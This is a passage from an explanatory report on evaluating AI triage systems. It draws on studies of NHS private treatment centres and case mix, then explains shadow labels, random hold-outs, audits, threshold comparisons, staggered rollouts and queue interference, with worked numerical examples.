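In the early 2000s, people in England could wait more than a year for planned surgery. The government paid private companies to set up Independent Sector Treatment Centres, which did routine operations such as hip replacements and cataract surgery for NHS patients. The first opened in 2003. Because the centres had no intensive care units, their contracts allowed them to refuse riskier patients, who remained the responsibility of public hospitals. The private surgeons therefore received the easier cases, as an AI system does when cases are triaged by difficulty.

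*Does Competition from Private Surgical Centres Improve Public Hospitals' Performance?* (Cooper, Gibbons and Skellern, 2016) describes the grounds on which private surgical centres could refuse patients, which typically included age, having no carer at home and poor general health. Anaesthetists grade patients' health from 1 (healthy) to 5 (gravely ill), and the centres could usually refuse anyone at grade 3 or above. In 2010, 20 percent of hip replacement patients at NHS hospitals were at grade 3 or 4, compared with 6 percent at the centres. For knee replacements, the figures were 19 and 8 percent.

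An early comparison of results, Browne, Jamieson and colleagues (2008), in *Case-mix & patients' reports of outcome in Independent Sector Treatment Centres*, covered 769 patients at six centres and 1,895 at 20 NHS providers. Patients reported their own symptoms before and after surgery. The centres' patients started out healthier on the whole, and adjusting for this removed part of their advantage:

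| Operation | Centres' advantage after surgery, unadjusted | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Cataract surgery (points on a vision score) | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Hip replacement (points on a hip score) | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Knee replacement (points on a knee score) | 2.8 | 0.9 (not significant) |

Patients at the centres also reported fewer complications after cataract, hernia and knee operations, even after adjustment. But the evidence was weak. The centres that took part recruited nearly all of their eligible hip and knee patients, while the NHS providers recruited just over half. The risk models were also poor at predicting who would do badly. They scored about 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, so adjusting with them could not remove much of the difference between easy and difficult patients.

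*Outcomes for surgical procedures funded by the English health service* (Crothers, Liaqat and colleagues, 2021) found a similar result in a far larger sample, 3.67 million NHS-funded operations of 18 types at public hospitals and all kinds of private provider. It matched patients on age, sex, ethnicity, deprivation, comorbidity and year. Stays were shorter at private hospitals for every type of operation, and 3.3 percent of the private hospitals' patients had an emergency readmission within 28 days, compared with 5.0 percent of the matched patients at public hospitals. Chance is an unlikely explanation in a study this large, but Crothers and colleagues say they cannot rule out that private hospitals treated easier cases in ways the records don't show.

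Anderson, Friebel and colleagues (2024), in *Patient outcomes, efficiency, and adverse events for elective hip and knee replacement*, tried to account for hidden differences in case difficulty. They studied about 532,000 NHS-funded operations between 2016 and 2019, first with ordinary adjustment and then with distance to hospitals as an *instrumental variable*, which is something that affects where patients go but is not otherwise connected to their outcomes. Patients who live closer to a private hospital than to a public one are more likely to use the private one, and where they live is presumably unrelated to how difficult their operation would be.

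Suppose private hospitals treat 40 percent of the patients who live near one and 20 percent of everyone else, and 5.9 percent of the patients who live near one are readmitted, compared with 6 percent of the rest. A 20-point difference in private treatment then goes with a 0.1-point difference in readmissions, which implies that private treatment lowers a patient's risk of readmission by about half a percentage point. Hidden differences in difficulty should cancel out, because easy and difficult patients live in both kinds of place.

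The table shows how the study's results for private hospitals differ from those for NHS hospitals, in percentage points:

| Outcome | No adjustment | Ordinary adjustment | Using distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency readmission within 28 days | −2.3 | −1.8 | −0.6 (not significant) |
| Transfer to another hospital | −0.9 | −0.8 | +0.5 (not significant) |
| Infection caught in hospital | −1.3 | −1.2 | −0.6 |
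| Stay of more than two days after surgery | −13.3 | −11.7 | +26.5 |

Ordinary adjustment made little difference to the private hospitals' advantage, while using distance removed most of it. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the private hospitals' patients were probably easier cases in ways that the records miss. Crothers and colleagues matched patients on their recorded characteristics and got much the same result as ordinary adjustment.

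The distance estimates are less precise, though. For readmissions, the margin of error is from 1.9 points lower to 0.7 points higher, so private hospitals may still have a real advantage. The result for long stays changes so much that distance may reflect something else, such as local habits in when hospitals send patients home. A model that used the distances to the nearest private and public hospitals as two separate instruments failed a standard test of validity. The study is good evidence that ordinary adjustment missed some differences in case difficulty, but it gives only a rough estimate of how much.

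Inspectors' ratings are another way to compare hospitals, and they depend less directly on how patients fare. *Determinants of quality in the independent and public hospital sectors in England* (Bullen, Wattal and colleagues, 2025) reports that inspectors had rated 86 percent of private hospitals "good" or "outstanding", compared with 58 percent of NHS hospitals. Hospitals that offered fewer services tended to get better ratings. Case mix may still affect the ratings, because the standards may be easier to meet for a hospital with a narrow range of healthier patients.

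### What happened to the public hospitals

Cooper and colleagues studied the public hospitals near the new centres. These hospitals were in a similar position to staff after an AI has taken the easy cases. The government had placed the centres where waiting times were long, not where hospitals were inefficient. Before the centres opened, nearby hospitals had followed almost the same trends as other hospitals on measures other than waiting times, so the researchers could compare how the two groups changed afterwards.

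The nearby hospitals' hip and knee patients became sicker. Their average comorbidity score worsened by 12 percent, and the share with a high score rose by 6.5 percentage points. These patients also stayed in hospital longer after surgery. A manager who looked only at length of stay might have thought the hospitals were getting less efficient.

But the time between admission and surgery fell by 16 percent, and the share of patients who had surgery on the day they arrived rose by 24 percentage points. Cooper and colleagues measured the wait before surgery separately from the recovery after it because a patient's health affects the wait much less. Total length of stay would have mixed changes in efficiency with changes in patients' health. The researchers take the shorter wait as a sign that competition made the hospitals more efficient, even as their patients got harder to treat.

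A support desk could divide its handle time in a similar way. A harder problem probably lengthens the conversation more than it lengthens routine steps, such as opening the customer's record or writing up notes. If only the conversations get longer, a harder caseload is the more likely explanation. If the routine steps also take longer, the way staff work or their software may have changed.

From 2006, existing private hospitals could also treat NHS patients, and their entry affected public hospitals differently than the treatment centres had. They soon did more NHS work than the centres. *Divided by choice?* notes that many of these hospitals also lacked intensive care, so there too patients' health limited who could be treated. Kelly and Stoye (2020), in *The Impacts of Private Hospital Entry on the Public Market*, found that the entry of one of these hospitals raised the number of NHS-funded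 hip replacements in the area by 12 percent and cut waiting times by 11 percent. Public hospitals did as many of the operations as before, and their readmission rates didn't change.

Most of the private hospitals' NHS patients in this study were therefore additional patients, not ones taken from public hospitals. NHS-funded patients as a whole became slightly healthier, perhaps because surgeons began to operate on milder cases once there was room for them. This change could improve average results across all patients even if no hospital treated anyone better.

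The private share of this work is still growing. According to *Mind the Gap*, it rose from 5.6 percent of NHS-funded planned admissions in 2019–20 to 7.5 percent in 2022–23, and the government announced a further expansion in January 2025. How much harder the public hospitals' caseload becomes will depend on whether the additional private patients would otherwise have come to them. Similarly, an AI's effect on the case mix of the staff who work beside it depends on whether they would otherwise have handled its cases. A chatbot that answers only questions nobody would have phoned about doesn't change the staff's case mix, even if its deflection rate is high.

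## Study designs that keep the comparison fair

A company that plans its evaluation before launching an AI can avoid some problems of statistical adjustment, because it can control which cases the AI receives and record what would have happened to them otherwise.

### Shadow labels

To use shadow labels, the company runs one fixed version of the AI on every incoming case before launch and records whether the AI would have taken the case. Staff still handle all the cases and don't see the output. After launch, the company keeps some workers or sites without the AI as a control group and continues to label their cases. It can then compare the two groups of staff on the cases the AI would not take.

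Suppose the original support desk does this and finds that staff working alongside the AI average 10.4 minutes per contact, while the control group averages 7.2 overall. But on the contacts the AI would leave to people, the control group also averages 10.4, so the AI hasn't changed how fast people work. The labels at Taobao allowed this kind of comparison.

Hospitals call a run with hidden output a *silent trial*. *STEP* (2026), which presents software for running such trials in pathology, describes them as a bridge between tests on old data and trials that affect patients. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported the AI's technical accuracy, but far fewer checked its output against the clinical facts on site. That check is needed to tell whether the AI would have been right, because the hidden output alone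 shows only what it would have done.

The label used to group cases must not depend on anything the AI can change. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied a tool at 15 clinics in Nairobi that reads clinicians' notes during a visit and shows a red alert if it finds a serious problem. The clinics gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of their clinicians and ran it silently for the others. Over the study, the share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45 to 35 percent among clinicians who saw the alerts, but stayed at 45 to 50 percent among those who didn't. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians learned from the alerts to avoid common mistakes.

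Clinicians with the tool had learned to avoid some red alerts, so visits with red alerts were no longer alike in the two groups. These clinicians made 31.5 percent fewer diagnostic errors in visits with a red alert about the diagnosis, but that comparison leaves out the visits in which they avoided one. The 16 percent reduction across all visits doesn't have this problem. Labeling visits by the patient's complaint at arrival would also have avoided it.

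Updates to the AI cause a different problem. Suppose a new version of the support desk's AI takes all 600 routine contacts instead of 500, but the control group's labels still come from the old version. Staff with the AI now handle only complex contacts, which average 12 minutes, while the contacts labelled for people in the control group still average 10.4. Staff with the AI seem 15 percent slower, though nobody's speed has changed. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) notes that editing a language-model system's prompts or documents can also change the system. The company should therefore store each customer's first message and relabel both groups' contacts whenever the system changes.

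Shadow labels work less well when escalation depends on how the conversation goes. A silent AI can read a customer's first message and label whether it would have started the contact, but it can't label whether it would have finished, because the customer never sees its replies.

Suppose that control staff average 6 minutes on the contacts that the AI would start. In the other group, the AI finishes 40 percent of these alone and staff spend 9 minutes on each of the rest, so staff time falls from 6 minutes per contact to 5.4 (0.6 × 9). The time added by the AI's failed attempts is less certain, because nobody observed how long staff would have taken on those contacts without the AI. If they would have taken the average 6 minutes, the failed attempts added 3 minutes each. But if the contacts that the AI finished would have taken a person 3 minutes each, the others would have taken 8 (0.4 ×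 3 + 0.6 × 8 = 6), and the failed attempts added only 1 minute each.

### Random hold-outs

In a *random hold-out*, the AI identifies the cases it could take. Before it replies, the company randomly selects a small share of them to send to people instead. Unlike a shadow label, a hold-out shows how people actually perform on these cases, including the easy ones they otherwise no longer see.

The analysis should count each case under the route the draw assigned, even if the AI later escalated it or the customer insisted on a person. Researchers call this an *intention-to-treat* analysis. Suppose the AI finishes 60 of the 100 cases assigned to it and solves 95 percent of those, while people solve 70 percent of the 40 it escalates. Then 85 percent of the cases assigned to the AI are solved. If people solve 90 percent of the held-out cases, assigning cases to the AI lowers the share solved by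 5 percentage points, but a company that counted only the cases the AI finished would report a 5-point gain.

A large recruitment firm ran an experiment of this kind. Jabarian and Henkel, in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned applicants for real jobs to an interview with a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters then evaluated the interviews and decided whom to hire. According to the experiment's registration, *Voice AI and Job Interviews* (2025), applicants were randomized after an initial screening, and a third group could choose their interviewer.

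*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, reports a main comparison of 53,660 applicants assigned directly to a person or the AI. The AI group received 12 percent more job offers, and 18 percent more of its applicants started work and stayed at least a month, so the extra offers don't seem to have gone mainly to people who soon left. Some applicants refused the AI interview or had technical trouble. Leaving them out would have made the groups different, because nobody assigned to a person faced those problems.

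The experiment also shows why a company should count all the work that follows an interview. Recruiters took about twice as long to review the notes from AI interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, so counting only interviewing hours would have overstated the time saved.

A hold-out can be cheap. The support desk's AI takes 6,000 routine contacts a year, which would each take a person 4 minutes. If people solve about 90 percent of them and the AI about 85 percent, the cost and precision after a year would be:

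| Share held out | Contacts sent to people | Staff time | Margin of error for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 300 | 20 hours | ±3.5 points |
| 10% | 600 | 40 hours | ±2.6 points |
| 50% | 3,000 | 200 hours | ±1.7 points |

The smallest hold-out is enough to detect a 5-point difference, though not to measure it precisely. Rare harms would need far more cases.

A hold-out measures how staff perform now, though. Staff who receive 25 of these contacts a month instead of 500 may be out of practice, so their results show what would happen if the company sent one more contact to a person today, not how well staff would do if the company had never introduced the AI.

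The ethical case for a hold-out is strongest when nobody knows which route is better. If one route becomes clearly worse, continuing the experiment harms the people assigned to it, so the company should decide in advance what result would end the experiment. The company can also exclude cases where a mistake would be serious. For scarce services, *Learning Treatment Effects during Resource Allocation via Priority-Queue Randomization* (2026) proposes randomising cases between priority queues, with probabilities that balance the expected benefit to people against the precision of the estimates.

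Avoiding experiments also has a drawback, because the AI may go into use with little evidence about its effects. HealthDay (2026) describes a review that found that, of 1,357 AI medical devices authorised in the United States, researchers had evaluated only three for clinical effectiveness.

### Auditing cases that the AI cleared

If nobody rechecks the cases an AI clears, its mistakes may stay hidden, which is the verification bias described for breast screening. The company can look for these mistakes by auditing a random sample. It lists every cleared case, gives each a known chance of selection, and has experts check the selected cases without seeing the AI's reasoning.

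Not every case needs the same chance of selection. An auditor may want to check more of the cases about which the AI was least sure. Each error found then has to count for more than one case, in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. The estimated number of errors among all cleared cases is

Σ *yᵢ* / *πᵢ*

where the sum covers the audited cases, *yᵢ* is 1 if case *i* was an error and 0 if it wasn't, and *πᵢ* is its chance of selection. An error found among cases with a 1 in 20 chance counts as 20 errors.

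An audit that finds no errors shows only that the error rate is probably below some limit. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* random checks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* checks without an error, the upper 95 percent confidence limit for the error rate is about 3/*n*. This is called the *rule of three*. For example, 300 checks without an error put the limit at about 1 percent. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying the harms of treatments, recommends the rule for samples of more than 30. It also advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm.

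Before the Nairobi experiment, the clinics audited 100 random cases handled with an earlier version of their tool. One had too little documentation to assess, and none of the other 99 responses was unsafe. By the rule of three, up to 3 percent of responses could still have been unsafe, or 12,000 a year at 400,000 visits with one response each. The audit found no evidence of that many, but it was too small to rule them out.

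The limit is more serious in breast screening. In the example with 10,000 mammograms, the AI cleared 5,700, of which 3 showed cancer. An audit of 5 percent would check 285 of these and find 0.15 cancers on average. It would have an 86 percent chance of finding none, and the rule of three would then put the upper bound at 60 cancers among the cleared mammograms, as many as there were among all 10,000 women. If the audit found one cancer, the estimate would be 20. To have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the 3 cancers, the programme would have to check about 3,600 of the cleared mammograms, which would cancel most of the saving.

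The audit would find more missed cancers if it chose mammograms by risk. Suppose that 2 of the 3 cancers are among the 700 cleared mammograms with the highest AI scores. The programme could check 210 of those and 75 of the other 5,000, still 285 in total. It would find 0.6 cancers on average, four times as many as before. Without weights to correct for the extra high-risk mammograms, the audit would overstate the rate of missed cancers about fourfold. But with weights, a single cancer among the 75 low-risk mammograms would count as 67, so the estimate could still be far off.

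Rereading the mammograms also misses cancers that radiologists can't see. In the example, radiologists would have found only 2 of the 3 cancers. A screening programme therefore needs to follow up the women whose mammograms the AI cleared, across several screening rounds or many sites.

Audits work much better when errors are common. If the support desk's AI fails to resolve 15 percent of its contacts, checking 300 of them would measure the failure rate to within about 4 percentage points.

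### Cases on either side of a threshold

Many AI systems produce a score and act only when it passes a threshold. Cases just above and just below the threshold should be almost alike, so a sudden jump in outcomes there is probably an effect of the AI's action. Researchers call this comparison a *regression discontinuity design*. It needs no random assignment, so it is useful when a company has already launched its AI.

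Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, used this design at Stanford Hospital. Every 15 minutes, an AI scored each patient's risk of deterioration from 0 to 100. When a score reached 65, the system alerted the patient's nurse and doctor and prompted them to confer and go through a checklist.

The researchers took each patient's highest score and fitted one line to the outcomes below 65 and another to those above. The gap between the lines at 65 is the estimated effect of the alert. Among patients at the threshold, the alert reduced the share who had an emergency team call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points. The range of uncertainty was wide, from 0.8 to 20.1 points, because only about 950 of the 9,938 patients had a highest score within 7 points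 of the threshold.

The design fails if people can push cases across the threshold, or if something else changes there. Gallo and colleagues found no unusual cluster of scores near 65, and no jump in patients' ages or other illnesses at that score. In a placebo test, they found no significant jump in outcomes at 65 among earlier patients whose scores the hospital had calculated without sending alerts, as expected if the alerts caused the later jump.

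The result is still uncertain. When the researchers included patients more than 9 points from the threshold, the margin of error included zero. They found no significant effect on deaths. Staff decide whether to make emergency calls and transfers, so the conversation that followed an alert might have replaced some of them without making patients healthier. The alert could also have changed a patient's later scores, and so the highest score used in the comparison, though the researchers saw no sign of this.

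Some systems make an action more likely above the threshold, but not certain. *Can routine assessment of older people's mental health lead to improved outcomes*, a study that used a threshold on a depression questionnaire, calls this a *fuzzy* design, as opposed to a *sharp* one, in which everyone above the threshold is offered the action. Suppose the share of contacts that a chatbot handles jumps by 60 percentage points at its threshold, and the rate of repeat contacts jumps by 3 points. If crossing the threshold affects repeat contacts only by changing who or what handles the contact, the chatbot raises the repeat rate by 3 / 0.6 = 5 points among the customers whose route changed.

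A threshold comparison measures the effect only for borderline cases, which is a serious limit for AI triage. Under the rule that Okati and colleagues derived, a company with enough staff time sets the threshold where the AI and a person would do equally well. A threshold comparison would find no difference there, even if the AI did far better than people on most of its other cases. The comparison is more useful for checking whether the threshold is in the right place. If people clearly do better than the AI on cases it only just keeps, the company should consider giving more of those cases to people.

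### Introducing the AI at different times

A company with several sites can introduce the AI at one site after another, ideally in random order. Researchers call this a *stepped-wedge* design if every site eventually gets the AI. Sites still waiting for the AI show what would have happened without it. Suppose staff at a site with the AI cut their time on complex contacts from 12 minutes to 11, while staff at a waiting site cut theirs from 12 to 11.5 over the same months. The AI's estimated effect is to save half a minute per complex contact.

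*Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* describes a plan to introduce a similar alert in six general medicine units of a US hospital. With so few units, an unrelated change in one of them, such as a new manager, could noticeably shift the result. Adding patients in the same units wouldn't fix this. The comparison also has to cover either all arriving cases or cases with the same shadow label.

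The AI's effect may also grow over time. In Nairobi, clinicians with the tool made 4.3 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it in the first month, and 12.7 percent fewer in the main study period, after the clinics had improved the tool and coached its users. Suppose two clinics saw the same growth in effect but started at different times. While the later clinic went from no reduction to 4 percent, the earlier one might go from 4 to 13 percent. An analyst who used the earlier clinic as the control would conclude that the tool had increased errors at the later one. Only sites that don't yet have the AI are safe controls, so the comparison has to end when the last site receives it.

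### When both groups share a queue

Randomising individual cases works well when one case doesn't affect another. But if cases in both groups wait for the same staff, an AI that handles cases in one group also shortens the wait for the other. Researchers call this *interference*.

Suppose the original support desk keeps its 15 agents and randomly makes the AI available to half of its customers. The AI takes half of those customers' contacts, or 25 of the 100 that arrive each hour. Under the Erlang C assumptions, the mean waits are:

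| | AI for nobody | AI for half of customers | AI for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who need an agent | 46 seconds | 14 seconds | 4 seconds |
| All customers without access to the AI | 46 seconds | 14 seconds | – |
| All customers with access to the AI | – | 7 seconds | 2 seconds |

The experiment compares 7 seconds with 14 and finds a saving of 7 seconds per customer, but giving everyone the AI would save 44 seconds. The experiment finds no saving for customers who need an agent, because both groups wait in the same queue.

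Jia, Johari and colleagues (2026), in *Experimentation for Different Scheduling Policies on Queues*, measured this bias in simulations of a data centre with 20 servers. They compared sending each task to the shortest queue among two randomly chosen servers with sending it to the shortest among three. When the servers were busy 90 percent of the time, checking two instead of three lengthened the average response time by 0.566 times the mean service time, but an experiment that randomised individual tasks estimated the difference at 0.316. When the servers were busy 70 percent of the time, the bias was much smaller, with an estimate of 0.208 against a true difference of 0.252.

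Interference can reverse a result. When servers took time to report the length of their queues, checking only two still lengthened responses by 0.233 at 90 percent, but in the experiment with individual tasks, responses appeared to become slightly shorter.

Randomising whole sites with separate queues removes the interference, but sites differ, so a reliable comparison needs many of them. Dividing one desk into two teams also works in principle. However, customers of both teams would wait longer than at an undivided desk run the same way, because each team would lose some of the benefit of pooling.

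The other common remedy is a *switchback* experiment, which switches the AI on or off for everyone at once, with the on and off periods in random order. Each period has to be long enough for the queue from the previous one to clear. In a simulation by Jia and colleagues where the true difference was 0.561, the estimate was 0.262 with periods of 10 mean service times and 0.499 with periods of 100. For contacts that average 7.2 minutes, 100 service times would be 12 hours.

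Longer periods also have a drawback, because demand may change between them. Li, Johari and colleagues (2023) simulated switchbacks in *Experimenting Under Stochastic Congestion*, using arrival records from an emergency department. Periods of one day worked fairly well, perhaps because arrivals varied more within a day than from one day to the next. A support desk that runs a switchback also has to assign repeat contacts to the period in which the customer first got in touch. Otherwise, a problem that the AI failed to solve on Monday may count against the staff on Tuesday.

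### Estimating the effect from the queue itself

Researchers can sometimes randomise individual cases and use what they know about the queue to correct the result. Li and colleagues studied a single-server queue where customers see the price and the queue's length before deciding whether to join. The company wants to know how a small price change would affect the number of customers served.

To see how the correction works, suppose an agent has no waiting line, so customers who find the agent busy leave. If willing customers arrive as fast as the agent can serve them, the agent is busy half the time. Suppose also that a discount offered to randomly chosen customers makes 10 percent more of them willing to buy. In the experiment, customers offered the discount are 10 percent more likely to be served. But if everyone got the discount, the number served would rise by only about 5 percent, because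 the extra customers would keep the agent busy when others arrived. The correction multiplies the measured 10 percent by the fraction of time the agent is free, which is one half, to get the right answer of about 5 percent.

For longer queues, Li and colleagues proved that the effect of a small price change on the number served is

*μπ*₀ Σ (*λₖ*′ / *λₖ*) × (*πₖ*₊₁ + *πₖ*₊₂ + …)

Here *μ* is the rate at which a busy server finishes customers, *πₖ* is the share of time with *k* customers in the system, *λₖ* is the rate at which customers join when *k* are already there, and *λₖ*′ is how much the price changes that rate. The experiment measures *λₖ*′ / *λₖ* separately at each queue length. The company gets the other quantities by watching the queue, so it never has to give everyone the new price.

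In the emergency department simulation, this method, applied to six-hour windows, had a smaller error than any of the switchbacks. But it assumes a single server, equally fast service for every customer and a small change. An AI that takes half of a desk's contacts violates the last two assumptions, because the change is large and the contacts left for staff take longer. A company could use the same idea but would need a model of its own queue.

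Jia and colleagues developed a more general correction from an earlier method by Farias and colleagues. They add the response times of the next several hundred tasks to each task's result, so that the result also reflects the delays each decision causes later. This makes the estimate noisy. To reduce the noise, they make a second estimate from queue lengths and combine the two, using *Little's law*, by which the average number of tasks in a system equals the arrival rate times the average time each task spends there.

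At 90 percent utilisation, the combined estimate was 0.540, close to the true 0.566. But it was too high when servers were slow to report their queues, at 0.308 instead of 0.233. Each simulation used about 18 million tasks. A support desk with 100 contacts an hour would need 20 years to collect that many, so a switchback or a comparison of sites is probably more practical there.

After these corrections, a result still depends on staffing. Boutilier, Jónasson and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions*, modelled trials in which participants sometimes need help from a limited number of staff. Adding participants without adding staff lengthens the wait for help, which can shrink the measured effect so much that a larger trial is less likely to detect it. They cite a trial of support for heart attack patients that found no benefit. A later analysis found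 that patients who got help quickly were more likely to resume their medication, and that limited capacity had affected how quickly help came. For the same reason, an AI that relies on people for escalated cases could look better in a well-staffed pilot than after full deployment.

### Figures that a company should publish

To check a claim about a deployed AI, outsiders need figures for all arriving cases and enough detail to separate the AI's effect from changes in case mix and staffing. The minimum set is:

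| Figures to publish | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|
| Number of arriving cases of each type, with and without the AI, using labels fixed before the AI replies | Whether the case mix was the same |
| Number that the AI finished, the AI escalated, people handled from the start, or customers abandoned | Whether the results include every case |
| Share solved or decided correctly, and share of customers who came back within a stated time, by assigned route | Whether outcomes improved for everyone who arrived |
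| Staff handle time for each type, and total staff hours including supervision and corrections | Whether people worked faster and how much labour the AI saved |
| Mean wait from first contact, number of staff and their utilisation | Whether a change in staffing could explain a change in waiting |
| Number of cases the AI cleared, number audited, method of selection and checking, and errors found | How many mistakes the AI could have missed |
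| How the company chose the cases or sites for comparison, with margins of error | Whether the groups were alike and whether chance could explain the result |
| Dates of changes to the AI, the labels or the definitions | Whether the figures describe the same system throughout |

The company should give outcomes and handle times for each combination of case type and assigned route. With only separate totals by type and by route, readers can't tell whether the AI did better than people on the same type of case. If some combinations contain too few cases to protect customers' privacy, the company can merge similar types, as long as it merges them the same way for both routes.
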